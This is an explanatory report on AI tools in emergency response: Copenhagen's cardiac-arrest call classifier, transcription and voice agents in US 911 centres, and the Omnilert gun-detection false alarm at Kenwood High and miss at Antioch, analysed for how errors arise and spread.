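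*When the machine is wrong* (Blomberg, Jensen and colleagues, 2023), a later study of the same period, examined the model's errors. Trained auditors assessed the calls. In 31% of the missed arrests, the caller described a completely different condition. In 28% the caller said the patient was breathing normally, and in 23% there was a language barrier.

These calls are difficult for people too. The classifier works from a transcript of the caller's words, so a caller who says that a gasping man is breathing normally can mislead both the classifier and the call-taker. This means they are not independent checks. Call-takers recognised 77.5% of all arrests, but 90.5% of flagged arrests when they received no alert. These shares would be about the same if the two made unrelated errors, although the excluded calls may account for some of the difference. The language barriers also suggest that the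 classifier may give the least help to callers who already struggle to make themselves understood.

Whether an alert counts as false can depend on how the study defines a true case. In 13% of the false alerts, the patient had irreversible signs of death. The model had detected a real emergency，but these were not cases for resuscitation and the study counted them as errors. In another 28%, the caller had reported that the patient was unconscious, which any call-taker would treat as serious.

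### What happened after the trial

Copenhagen kept the tool. *Kunstig intelligens kommer patienterne til gavn* (2021), Region Hovedstaden's catalogue of its AI projects, lists it as permanent decision support. Freddy Lippert, who directed the emergency service and co-authored the trial, says in the catalogue that staff recognise at best 75% of arrests and that the AI makes it possible to recognise 10% more. That is close to the model's advantage when measured on its own, but the trial had tested whether this advantage carried over to call-takers and found no clear sign that it did.

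*Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, a 2025 review by Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, repeats the same confusion. They write that the trial "further validated" real-time support and quote the 93.1% and 90.5% without adding that the difference was not statistically significant. *Cardiac Arrest*, another 2025 review, correctly reports that the same figures show no significant improvement.

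Newer evidence has not settled the matter. Lee and colleagues searched for studies of AI in ambulance call-taking and dispatch published between January 2021 and August 2026. They found 18, only two of them randomised trials. One was the Copenhagen trial, which they rated as having some risk of bias. A Swedish study had tested a similar model on past calls. The model recognised 86% of cardiac arrests and took a median of 72 seconds, compared with 94 for staff. These results resemble Copenhagen's before its trial, and they likewise don't show what staff would do with the alerts.

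The second randomised trial, published in 2026, also took place in Sweden but tested a different task. When there were too few ambulances, a model used call records and staff notes to assess the risk of patients with less urgent problems, helping dispatchers decide whom to send help to first. Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of cases with the model and 62.5% without it. The difference was only just statistically significant (P = .047), and Lee and colleagues rated the trial's risk of bias as high, but it is some evidence that software can change decisions. This may be easier when ranking patients who are already waiting, because nobody has to abandon their own view of a call in the middle of it.

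The 2024 research report from Præhospitalt Center, the ambulance research unit in the neighbouring Zealand region, describes a stroke model developed with Corti. On calls to Copenhagen's medical helpline, the model recognised 63% of strokes, while staff recognised 52.7%. Pilots of Corti's approach in French and Italian emergency centres began in 2018 but ran into privacy problems and difficulty obtaining data, according to *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence*, by EENA, the association for Europe's emergency number.

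The Seattle Fire Department uses Corti's software for almost the opposite purpose. Beekman (2026), in *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls*, reported that the AI listens to all of the city's 911 medical calls and, since December 2023, has prompted dispatchers to transfer callers with minor problems to a nurse line in Texas. A false prompt could delay an ambulance for somebody who needs one, whereas a false alert in Copenhagen could send a crew unnecessarily. The contractor that runs the nurse line does not have to meet the usual ambulance response times for transferred callers. In 2022, before the prompts began, Pamela Hogan, a retiree, waited more than ten hours for an ambulance after being transferred to the line. She never received care and died in her apartment, and her estate is suing.

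Dispatchers can ignore the prompts without penalty, but the prompts may have more influence than Copenhagen's alerts did. In a Corti news release, the department's medical director, Michael Sayre, credited the technology with a 50% increase in calls sent to the nurse line. The department later corrected the figure to 32%. Neither figure comes from a randomised comparison, so other changes may have contributed. Like the number of calls closed by Monterey County's system, the number of transfers does not show whether the software chose the right callers. Sayre had hoped the prompts would make dispatchers use the nurse line more consistently, but he said in 2025 that this had not happened.

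Sayre also co-authored the Copenhagen trial. In the same 2025 presentation, he said the system had proved it could work and that the next step was to turn it on for more serious calls. The department told Beekman it had no figures to share on whether the AI was improving outcomes for callers.

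## Transcripts, summaries and voice agents in American 911 centres

Copenhagen's software turned speech into text but showed call-takers only an alert, and they had heard the caller themselves. American 911 centres are buying products that show call-takers a live transcript, translate it, condense it into an incident summary and send the summary to dispatchers and police officers, who did not hear the call. Related products answer the non-emergency line with a synthetic voice and identify callers who need to speak to a person.

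### How widely centres use them

In May 2024, fewer than a dozen localities in seven states were using or testing AI on non-emergency calls, according to a Stateline report summarised by NCJA, an American criminal justice association. The tools have spread quickly since. FOX 13's *New AI system to field non-emergency calls in the Salt Lake Valley* reports that 24 of Utah's 28 emergency call centres use such a system. In KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*, Max Keenan, who runs the Seattle company Aurelian, says its voice agent is used in about 15 states and by about 40% of departments in Washington state.

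National figures are vaguer. Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported in December that 42% of 911 centres are using, piloting or evaluating AI, based on answers from 740 emergency communications professionals. They thought AI should start with routine tasks such as transcription, non-emergency calls and translation. The respondents were individuals, and several may work at the same large centre, so 42% of respondents may not represent 42% of centres. The figure also combines centres that run AI on every call with those still comparing products.

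A day later, SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) put the figure at two-thirds rather than 42%. The research was by APCO International, a professional association that is also drafting an AI standard for centres, and RapidSOS, which sells them software. The article lists the same three priorities as Carey's report, so both probably describe one survey. If so, the centres that account for the difference are "exploring" AI but have not begun to evaluate it.

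"Using AI" can also mean many things. The equipment supplier Intrado (2026) claims that nearly half of 911 professionals already use it. In another survey, described in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, only one in four of the centres that had adopted AI used it for live transcription. A further 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated triage or virtual assistants. (That survey has a 42% of its own, which is the share of centres that did not use AI but were interested in it.)

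### Prepared, from the call to the patrol car

Prepared is an AI platform for 911 centres. Axon, the maker of Taser weapons and police body cameras, bought it in October 2025. Two articles on Police1, a police trade site, explain how it works. The company sponsored one, *How this AI assistant can create situational clarity*, and the other, about Delaware County, Pennsylvania, ends by directing readers to the company. Both are useful for understanding the product, but their claims about its benefits are marketing.

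When a 911 call arrives in Delaware County, the software fills in the phone number and an address, which it marks on a map. Anthony Mignogna, the county's chief of emergency communications, told Police1 that this address is "nearly 100% accurate". He cited no test to support the figure. Even a perfectly accurate address gives the location of the phone, which may not be where the emergency is, as when a woman calls about her father's fall from the other side of town.

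A live transcript then appears, with automatic translation from more than 30 languages. Speech recognition software picks the words that best fit both the sound and the surrounding words. When the sound is faint, the surrounding words count for more, so errors tend to be plausible and hard to spot. For example, "he has a gun" reads as smoothly as "he hasn't a gun". Mignogna values the transcript because staff can use it to double-check what they heard. This makes sense for English calls, since the call-taker can compare the text with the voice.

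Translation removes that check in the calls where staff depend on the software most. A call-taker who doesn't speak Farsi cannot tell whether the software misheard a word or translated it badly, and the only sign of an error may be an answer that doesn't fit the question.

The software also highlights details such as addresses, number plates and words like "gunshot" or "unconscious". In Delaware County, a "yes" to the question about weapons goes into a separate area of the screen. A simple keyword alert would react to "gun" in "there's no gun" and miss "he's strapped". A more capable language model can handle both, but only if the transcript is right. If the recogniser turns "he's got a gun" into "he's got it done", the weapons area stays empty, just as it would if the caller had never mentioned a weapon.

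The platform also starts an incident summary within seconds and keeps updating it. Dispatchers can read the transcript and prepare a response before the call-taker has sent them anything. At one large department, call-takers and dispatchers worked on separate floors and had to telephone each other about missing details. With Prepared, both groups can read the same summary. The platform also transcribes radio traffic and alerts dispatchers to words such as "mayday". If a centre has linked it to Fusus, Axon's software for real-time crime centres, a flagged word can help trigger a camera, a request for video or a drone.

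After the call, the platform can score how well the call-taker followed the centre's rules. Supervisors traditionally review a sample of calls, but the platform can score all of them. If the scoring relies on the transcript, a wrongly transcribed word will distort the score as it did the summary, so someone still has to listen to the audio to catch such errors.

### How often the text is wrong

Researchers usually measure the accuracy of transcripts by *word error rate*. They compare the software's text with a careful human transcript and count the words the software replaced (*S*), left out (*D*) and added (*I*). If the human transcript has *N* words, the rate is (*S* + *D* + *I*) ÷ *N*. At a rate of 5%, the transcript of a 300-word call contains 15 errors.

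Those 15 errors could all be in words like "um" and "the", but they could also include a "not". Suppose the response to a call depends on five words, such as the house number, the street, "not", "gun" and "upstairs". If each word independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all five are transcribed correctly 77% of the time. Nearly one call in four would then contain an error that matters, even though 95% of the words are right.

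The word error rate also varies between speakers. Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, ran interviews with Black and white Americans through systems from five large technology companies. The average error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. By the same rough calculation, all five words would be transcribed correctly about 12% of the time for Black speakers and 35% for white speakers. Today's systems are several generations newer and more accurate, so these figures should not be applied to a centre in 2026. The gap is still a good reason to measure accuracy separately for each group of callers, because average accuracy can be excellent even when one neighbourhood gets much worse transcripts.

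Transcripts can also contain sentences that nobody spoke. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's speech recogniser, Whisper, on recordings of people with and without aphasia, a disorder that affects speech. Whisper added whole phrases or sentences to about 1% of the transcripts, and about 38% of these additions contained something harmful, such as violence or a false association. The additions were more common when speakers paused for longer. Long pauses are common on emergency calls, because callers hide, listen for footsteps, or put the phone down to help someone. The researchers used versions of Whisper from 2023, and later systems may behave differently.

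Neither study used emergency calls, and 911 calls are harder to transcribe than interviews. A centre choosing a product would learn more by testing it on its own recordings, including whispered calls, calls from moving cars and calls in each of the area's main languages. The most useful measure would be recall for critical details, meaning the share of addresses, weapons, injuries and negations that reach the summary correctly. The Delaware County article gives no error rate for the transcript or the summary.

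Summaries need to be tested separately from transcripts because they can be wrong even when the transcript is perfect. Summarising software has to omit details before anyone knows which ones will matter. It may also combine two true statements into a false one, for example by reporting that the husband has a knife when the caller said the brother has it.

### One invented call

In a hypothetical 911 call, a woman has locked herself in an upstairs bathroom while her former partner stands outside the house. She whispers, and a fan is running.

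| Stage | Text | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Caller's words | He hasn't got the gun on him, it's in his truck. My brother's at the door talking to him. Fifteen Alder Court. | |
| Transcript | He has got the gun on him, it's in his truck. My brother's at the door talking to him. Fifty Alder Court. | A negation is lost and the house number is wrong |
| Summary | Caller's ex-partner is outside, armed with a gun. 50 Alder Court. | The brother and the truck are missing |
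| Officer's screen | DOMESTIC. MALE ARMED. 50 ALDER CT. | The ex-partner has become an unnamed male |

A few small changes have produced two distortions and two omissions. The officers go to the wrong house first. When they find the right one, they see two men at the door and cannot know that one is the caller's brother. They expect someone to be carrying a gun, and they may leave the truck unguarded.

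In the transcript, the man has the gun on him and the gun is also in his truck, a contradiction that an attentive reader might question. The summary omits the truck, which removes the contradiction and gives the officers a less accurate but more convincing text.

The call-taker is best placed to catch the errors, because she heard the woman. She might read the address back, or notice that the map shows the phone at number 15. But if a dispatcher reading ahead has already sent a car, the correction has to reach everyone who acted on the first version. It also has to be obvious, because an officer who read "50" while pulling out of the station will not keep checking whether the number has changed.

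Officers' reliance on these few words predates AI. Cottrell and Hsiung, in *Is your dispatch center ready for the next wave*, cite research by the criminologist Hal Pepinsky, who found that patrol officers almost never reported an offence unless the dispatcher had named one. Cottrell and Hsiung use this to argue for better training, and warn that an undertrained call-taker may now also feed bad data into the systems that the rest of the agency uses. The label in a summary matters for the same reason, since "noise complaint" may shape what officers look for when they arrive.

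### Emergencies on the non-emergency line

Voice agents act earlier and can keep a call from reaching staff at all. Prepared's agent answers the centre's ordinary ten-digit number in English or Spanish and asks what the caller needs. If it identifies an emergency, it transfers the call to a person. Otherwise it forwards the details to the right service, such as animal control or the roads department. Aurelian's agent in Snohomish County, Washington, works similarly, and callers can ask for a human.

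Non-emergency calls take up considerable time. The Salt Lake Valley centre handles about 1.1 million calls a year, 600,000 of them non-emergency. Its director, Ivan Whitaker, told FOX 13 that about 70% of the non-emergency callers could find their answers on Google. Fairfax County, Virginia, gets around 3,000 calls a day, about 60% of them non-emergency, according to the sponsored Police1 article.

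People call the non-emergency number because they think the matter is not urgent, and some are wrong. Someone with a mild stroke may not want to bother the ambulance service. Someone else may complain that a neighbour's dog has barked for three days, unaware that the neighbour, who lives alone, is lying on the kitchen floor. An experienced call-taker might ask when the caller last saw the neighbour. A voice agent could ask the same question, but if it treats the call as a noise complaint, animal control will get an accurate note about the dog with no indication that the neighbour may need help.

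Suppose that 1% of the Salt Lake Valley's 600,000 non-emergency calls a year are really emergencies, and that a voice agent transfers 98% of them to staff. It would miss the other 120, or about one every three days. If it also transferred 5% of the routine calls, staff would receive 29,700 of those along with the 5,880 emergencies, so only about one transfer in six would be a real emergency. Managers who had bought the agent to save time might then want it to transfer fewer calls, and it would miss more emergencies.

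Before the agent was introduced, callers to Snohomish County's non-emergency line waited 10 to 15 minutes, according to Derek Wilson, the centre's operations manager. Everyone with a misjudged emergency waited in that queue, whereas the agent answers at once. In the example, 98 emergencies in 100 would reach a person sooner than before, while the other two might not reach one at all. That exchange looks favourable if the agent offers a human at the end of every call, or if a call-taker reads its notes within the hour. If the notes go straight to another department, the delay for those two could last for days.

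Intrado's stated principle is that no AI system may send help, close an incident or make any real-world decision without a person's authorisation. Voice agents are difficult to reconcile with this principle. If an agent classifies a call as routine, staff may never open an incident, even though the agent hasn't closed one. That decision is also harder to review than a closed incident, because the centre's dispatch records may have no incident for the call.

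Some centres are introducing the agents gradually. Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) reports a phased start at Westcomm Regional Dispatch. Snohomish County, which reports that Aurelian's agent has handled more than 220,000 non-emergency calls since 2024, is now testing a second Aurelian product, Cora, on live 911 calls. Cora logs notes and addresses and suggests questions suited to the emergency. Call-takers can ignore the suggestions, but a suggested question can still narrow a conversation, as the older question cards did. Cora's choice of question would also depend on how accurately it had interpreted the call so far.

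### What already gets lost between caller and crew

Information degrades even without AI, which matters when judging these products. In *From 911 to Hospital*, Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 ambulance clinicians from municipal, private and volunteer services across the United States and traced the usual route of information. A dispatcher gathers details from the caller and sends them to the crew's screen and over the radio. The crew forms a picture of the scene on the way, revises it on arrival while coordinating with police and firefighters, and passes it to the hospital in a spoken report and an electronic record.

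Information can get lost at each handover. Drawing on earlier research, Hou and colleagues list problems such as congested radio channels, vehicle screens poorly suited to a changing scene, and incompatible health records. Busy crews miss radio messages. Two people can also interpret the same facts differently, and neither may notice until their actions conflict.

Stress causes further loss of information. In a simulated cardiac case that the study cites, highly stressed paramedics still carried out well-rehearsed checklists, but they communicated less well and later remembered less of the case. The interviewees similarly described tunnel vision and "falling to the level of training". A written summary that stays on the screen could help a stressed crew more than a radio message they heard once.

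The clinicians nevertheless had serious concerns about AI, including its reliability, how well it handles context and the extra work it might bring. Hou and colleagues also discuss how people who monitor an automated process notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. This problem applies directly to summaries. A call-taker has to decide what the caller meant in order to write a summary, but may approve a finished one after checking only that it reads sensibly.

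Shared summaries can also make errors harder to notice. If the dispatcher, the ambulance crew and the police each hear a slightly different version, somebody may notice the mismatch and ask about it. When they all read the same summary, they coordinate better if it is right, but if it is wrong, there are no differing versions to reveal the error.

Supporters of the technology can point to serious failures by human call-takers. In Lowell, Massachusetts, in 1995, a young girl rang 911 at about 11pm and whispered because a gunman was still in her home. English was not her first language, and a substitute call-taker answered. The substitute never made out the word "shooting", and the centre sent officers to a report of an injured child. They found the caller shot in the face and her three siblings dead. Ed Davis, a senior officer there at the time, believes AI could have made all the difference.

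It might have, but the call combined a whisper, a child's voice and an unfamiliar accent, and speech recognition has difficulty with all three. As with Copenhagen's classifier, the software is useful as a second check only if it catches what the call-taker misses. Neither Davis nor the sponsored article offers a test on calls like this one.

The case for translation is simpler. Monica Million, a former president of the professional association NENA, once took a call from a man at the side of a highway who was screaming in Farsi, which she couldn't identify. His mother was having a heart attack in the car. The interpreting service needed 12 minutes to work out what he was saying, and his mother died by the road. Even a flawed translation within a minute would have been far better than a 12-minute wait, provided the software could recognise Farsi through the screaming.

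In another example, a boat capsized in Lake Erie with four people aboard, and the centre's older technology placed the caller on shore. Prepared's GPS position put the boat seven miles out and tracked it as it drifted two miles, and rescuers reached everyone unharmed. Although this account also comes from the sponsored article, it is a concrete case of new software correcting an older system's distortion. The correction came from the satellite position, which has little to do with generative AI.

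Staffing problems give managers another reason to buy these tools. Police1's *How AI call automation can ease the strain on 911 centers* cites annual dispatcher turnover of 15% to more than 30%. Million says most centres have lowered their typing requirements to fill posts, which is why she calls transcription a "game-changer". Slower typists also lose details, and a tired call-taker can miss a word that software would catch.

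But staff still need the skill when the software stops working. NENA's *ICYMI* (2025) announced a survey, run jointly with the vendor Carbyne, that found a surge in system outages. According to EMS1, a trade site for ambulance services, 88% of centres had at least one in the past year, up from 75% the year before. Most of those outages may not have involved AI. But a centre that has come to depend on transcription could still end up in London's position in 1992, with staff falling back on a manual method that the centre no longer equips them to use.

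### Failures in service

The deaths in Lowell and beside the highway happened and have named witnesses, but most of the transcript and summary failures described above are possibilities inferred from how the tools work. Ramos reports in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that in May 2025, panels of police professionals and community members raised misread critical information as a potential danger. Many of them concluded that the advantages outweighed the risks if agencies took care.

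A lack of public cases would be reassuring only if people could recognise and report them. EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026) notes that the city's fire department analysed medical calls with AI for more than two years before the public learned of it. A caller whom a dispatcher transferred to the nurse line during that time had no reason to ask whether software had prompted the transfer. Similarly, an officer who arrives at the wrong house sees a wrong number on the screen, and unless the record shows whether a person or a program entered it, the error is recorded as a typing mistake.

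## Gun-detection cameras in Baltimore County and Nashville schools

On the evening of 20 October 2025, police officers with guns drawn handcuffed a 16-year-old, Taki Allen, outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. Software on the school's security cameras had flagged a bag of Doritos in his hand as a possible gun. School safety staff had recognised the false alarm and cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived. Nine months earlier, a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, had shot and killed another student in the cafeteria. That school used the same company's software, which raised no alert.

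Errors in 911 summaries are hard to trace, but these two failures left enough of a public record to show where each one began.

### From a camera frame to a call to the police

The software comes from Omnilert, a company based in Virginia. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist*, more than 600 schools in 50 districts use it. The Baltimore Banner reports that Baltimore County's school system introduced it in 2023 and has a three-year contract worth $2.6 million.

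The software runs on a school's existing cameras and searches the frames for people and the objects around them. If an object looks enough like a firearm, the software creates an alert. At Kenwood, Omnilert's own monitoring team then looked at the image. According to a company spokesperson in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips for a weapon*, the team "verified" the image because it closely resembled a gun. The team then forwarded it to school staff with a short video and the camera's location.

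The district's own safety staff decide whether to call the police. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), safety staff either validate the alert and notify the county police, or cancel it. Nobody should take further action after a cancellation. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts and cancellations, but only "for awareness purposes".

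Reviewers in such systems may see only what the software has flagged. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that its monitoring screens "stay absolutely blank" until the software identifies a gun. This protects privacy, as the company says, but it also means that reviewers cannot notice a gun the software has missed.

### Kenwood, minute by minute

The school system published this timeline eight days after the incident.

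| Time | Event | Status of the alert in Omnilert |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 pm | Omnilert issues the alert | Awaiting review |
| 7:05–7:06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police official who works with schools review the alert and cancel it | Cancelled |
| 7:17 pm | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct | Cancelled |
| 7:23 pm | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon | Cancelled |

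A school resource officer is a police officer assigned to a school. This one called the precinct because it was after school hours.

The three reviewers reached the right conclusion within two minutes. One of them worked with the police department, and ten of the 15 people who received the alert were from the police, so the department had the correction as early as the school system did. But the officers who drove to Kenwood were responding to the call to the precinct, and the cancellation was in a different system.

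The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed the link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came as another text. According to The Baltimore Banner, she told state investigators that she noticed it only after she had watched the video, tried to contact safety staff and heard from the police that they had cleared the grounds. The four students who later sued say she opened the original alert more than ten minutes after the cancellation, which would mean the cancellation was already on her phone.

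The message also became more certain as it passed from person to person. According to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarizes Ars Technica's reporting, the principal wrote that the object "might not" be a weapon. The officers responded to a report of a person with one. Their information was incomplete, because the cancellation never reached them, and distorted, because a doubtful image had been reported as an armed suspect.

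Some press accounts suggest that the alert was cancelled after the search. CBS News' *Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag for gun* describes the police search and then states that the safety department cancelled the alert "after confirming there was no weapon". The school system's timeline puts the cancellation at least 17 minutes before the police arrived. The students' lawyers, who have reason to challenge the school system's account, also say that officials cancelled the alert within two minutes.

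The confusion may come from the principal's letter to families. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling for review*, her description of contacting the school officer follows a sentence about the cancellation but gives no times. The order of events matters because if the reviewers had cancelled the alert only after the search, the obvious remedy would be faster review. At Kenwood the review was fast enough, but the officers were working from a message that had bypassed it, so a better camera image or a quicker reviewer would not have helped them.

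### What the Inspector General found

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education investigated after receiving several complaints about the system, and sent its findings to the county's superintendent in November 2025. It concluded that the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand, which held an item extending slightly beyond his fingers. Omnilert had earlier blamed the lighting, the colouring of the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The police had shown Allen the image, and he said it looked like a bag of chips.

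The investigators found no racial bias. Allen is Black, and his grandfather, who had questioned whether race played a part, still believes it did. The Banner explains that the software looks for moving objects and does not consider race or gender. But software can make more errors for one group without having race as an input, as the speech recognisers tested by Koenecke and colleagues did. A stronger test would compare how often the software raises false alerts for students of different races holding similar objects in similar light. That test would still not show whether the principal would have called the police about white students, which the grandfather also questioned.

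The investigators heard that administrators had attended in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody supplied attendance logs. They also noted that someone zooming in on a student's hand on the phone screen could overlook the text announcing a cancellation.

They recommended that the safety office review how many people receive alerts, that staff use the Omnilert app instead of text messages so that everybody sees an alert in the same format, and that school executives and police train on the notification rules twice a year. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* also reports that the school system loses control over alert notifications once the police are involved, a finding that deserved its own recommendation. Training principals better would make a mistaken call less likely, but it would not help the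 police to recognise one.

The school system agreed to adopt the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners that November. It also said the findings affirmed its own account, but that account had changed. Its spokesperson first said that the principal had followed protocol by alerting the school officer, then clarified that administrators are expected to work directly with central security staff. If the spokesperson could get the rule wrong in the days after the incident, a principal looking at a picture of an apparent gun could easily do the same.

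### What "fewer than 1%" means

Staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023, and the Inspector General's report stated that fewer than 1% of them required notifying the police. A stronger version of that claim has since appeared in the lawsuit. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* says the suit refers to a finding that more than 99% of alerts were "false positives that did not require a police response".

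These claims are different because an alert may correctly identify a gun that needs no police response, such as the pistol on a school officer's belt, and staff may send police in response to a false alert. On 7 November 2025, less than three weeks after the Kenwood incident, police searched Parkville High School in the same county because of an Omnilert alert and found no weapon, according to the AI Incident Database's page *Baltimore County Public Schools Community*.

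If reviewers never cancelled an alert that showed a real threat, fewer than one alert in 100 showed one. The figure therefore puts an upper limit on the system's precision, counting only alerts that show a real threat as true. It doesn't measure recall, because missed guns produce no alerts.

Even software that is good at recognising guns can have precision this low, because students with guns are so much rarer than students with phones, umbrellas and snacks. Lon Engel, a lawyer for the students, says the county gets 12 false positives a day. He did not give a source, but the number is consistent with thousands of alerts over about two years. If the software checks one frame a second from each of 9,500 cameras for ten hours a day, it checks 342 million frames daily, and 12 false alerts would mean one error in every 28.5 million frames.

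If Engel is right, the safety office cancels about a dozen alerts a day and has reason to call the police no more than about once every eight days. Its staff know from experience that an alert is probably false. A principal receives alerts for her own building and sees far fewer of them, so an image labelled as a possible gun is likely to alarm her more. The safety office staff, by contrast, could develop alert fatigue and cancel an alert about a real gun.

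### The lawsuit

Allen and three other students who were with him sued Omnilert, the county, its Board of Education, and individual school and police officials on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one of the groups representing them, describes the case in *Omnilert*. The students allege that police stopped and searched them unlawfully, that school officials lacked adequate procedures, and that Omnilert was negligent. No court has ruled on these claims.

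IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four Black Students* reports several details from the complaint, which says the software gave the alert a confidence rating of 90%. The principal allegedly took a screenshot of the original alert and sent it to the school officer, who forwarded it to the police. Officers set off at 7:21 pm, and at least six cars converged on the school. The complaint says officers made all four teenagers kneel, then handcuffed and searched them. CBS News reports that police detained all four but searched only one.

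The complaint also quotes messages that the principal and the school officer exchanged afterwards, in which both appear to find the episode funny. The messages may matter to a jury, but they were sent too late to affect what the police did.

The accounts also differ on whether the principal knew about the cancellation, a dispute that matters more to anyone redesigning the system. In WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police after AI system mistook chips for gun*, Engel says the principal "overrides the cancellation" and asks whether she had the authority. The Inspector General says she hadn't seen it. The Lawyers' Committee says she did not verify whether the alert was still active, which is consistent with the Inspector General's account. If she overrode the cancellation, the school system needs a rule about who may disagree with the reviewers, but if she missed it, the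 alert needs to display its status.

In their suit, the students also claim that the responding officers had the picture of Allen but did not look at it before drawing their guns. If so, the officers had a last chance to catch the error, although Omnilert's own team had looked at the image and seen a gun. The students accuse the school system of using the technology with "no standards or protocols to protect against false Alerts", according to the complaint quoted in *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips for gun* (Griffith, 2026). They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems without adequate procedures for verifying alerts, passing on cancellations and training staff.

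The school system and the police declined to comment on the suit. In 2025, the superintendent had said that the program "did what it was supposed to do". The London inquiry said something similar about the dispatch software it examined. Omnilert apologised for the students' fear and said it would respond in court. It told WMAR that its system sends anything that could be a firearm for review, "because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome", and that "a canceled alert must stay canceled".

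The company's argument for a low threshold is reasonable if a false alert only takes up a reviewer's time, but the consequences at Kenwood were far more serious. Omnilert also said that everyone who received the alert was notified of the cancellation. According to the complaint, an automated notice went to the original recipients. But the officers sent to the school were acting on a forwarded screenshot, and a notice to the original recipients does not automatically reach people who were forwarded the image.

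### Antioch, 22 January 2025

At Antioch High School, a 17-year-old student went from a restroom to the cafeteria and fired ten shots in 17 seconds. He killed a 16-year-old girl and wounded another student before killing himself. Omnilert's system was active throughout. According to news reports, it did not detect the pistol because no camera had a view of it.

In a more precise statement to Undark, Omnilert said that cameras were present but that the student did not brandish the weapon "within the field of view of cameras running visual gun detection". A school can therefore have cameras that record without searching for guns. Omnilert did not say whether a camera without detection had the pistol in view. It has since advised schools to enable detection on all eligible cameras where feasible.

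Testing the software on thousands of pictures of guns would not reveal this problem. In a real attack, the software's recall depends on whether the gun comes into view of a camera it monitors in time, and whether it recognises the gun. Suppose the software recognises 95% of the guns that come into view, but only 40% of attackers show a gun to a monitored camera before they start shooting. Its recall for attacks before the first shot would be 38% (0.95 × 0.40). Improving the recognition rate to 99% would raise this only to about 40%.

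An alert in the cafeteria might not have prevented the shooting either. The review at Kenwood was quick by ordinary standards but still took longer than the whole attack at Antioch. An alert might have helped staff elsewhere in the building lock their doors, but a camera would have had to detect the gun earlier to prevent the first shot.

Undark reports that critics of Nashville's security measures think a metal detector would probably have found the gun. Scanners at entrances are designed to detect hidden weapons, which camera software cannot do, but they can miss them. In 2022 a student carried a hunting knife through Evolv's AI-enhanced scanners at a school in Utica, New York, and later attacked a classmate with it. The US Federal Trade Commission cited the case when it accused Evolv of deceptive advertising, and a 2024 settlement barred the company from making unsupported claims about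 its products.

There is also little evidence that camera systems prevent shootings. Beidi Dong, a criminologist who co-wrote a 2024 paper on their limits, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that their success in the real world is still unknown. Baltimore County officials showed a councilman examples in which they said Omnilert had helped prevent bad outcomes, but their public statement does not describe any of them.

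### Which changes would have helped

A different alert threshold would not reliably have fixed either case. Setting it above 90% might have suppressed the Kenwood alert, but it would also hide real guns that score below the new limit. At Antioch, lowering the threshold would not have helped because no camera covered by the system captured the gun.

Allowing only the central safety office to request a police response based on a camera image would have most directly addressed what happened at Kenwood. If the principal had reached that office at 7:17, its staff could have told her they had cancelled the alert 11 minutes earlier. She did try to contact safety staff that evening, but it is unclear whether she did so before or after alerting the school officer. The rule works only if somebody answers the phone after hours, and it should still let anyone who sees a gun in person call 911.

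Reducing the number of people who receive alerts, which the Inspector General asked the district to consider, would close off other ways for an alert to reach the police. But a principal who hears of an alert before the review is complete can start locking doors, and the 17 seconds at Antioch show how much a minute can matter. The school system could keep that early warning and still stop principals from calling the police over an unreviewed or cancelled image.

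A cancellation also needs to replace the alert wherever the alert appears. When the principal opened the link, the word "cancelled" should have covered the picture and stayed there as she zoomed in, so that any screenshot she then took would include it. A screenshot taken before the review would not update, so the original image should include a notice that nobody has reviewed it yet and an instruction to check its status.

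Police need the same information in their dispatch software. The Lawyers' Committee recommends logging cancellations there automatically, requiring dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and telling officers when a call began with an AI alert. These steps would have given police a chance to stop the response between 7:17 and 7:21, even after the principal's mistake. But a cancelled alert should not block later reports from the same school, because a real gun could appear minutes after a false alert. The dispatcher would need to ask whether anyone has seen the weapon in person or only in the camera image.

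The Lawyers' Committee also wants designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That check is sensible when a principal has only the image the reviewers saw. But a principal who has heard a threat or seen the student in person has new evidence, and the reviewers may be wrong. That principal needs a quick way to reach them and a clear rule for what to do if they don't answer.

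Maryland has begun a two-year study of how middle and high schools can detect deadly weapons and quickly report them to the police, according to the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025). Given the Kenwood case, the state should probably also measure how quickly a cancellation reaches officers who are already on their way.

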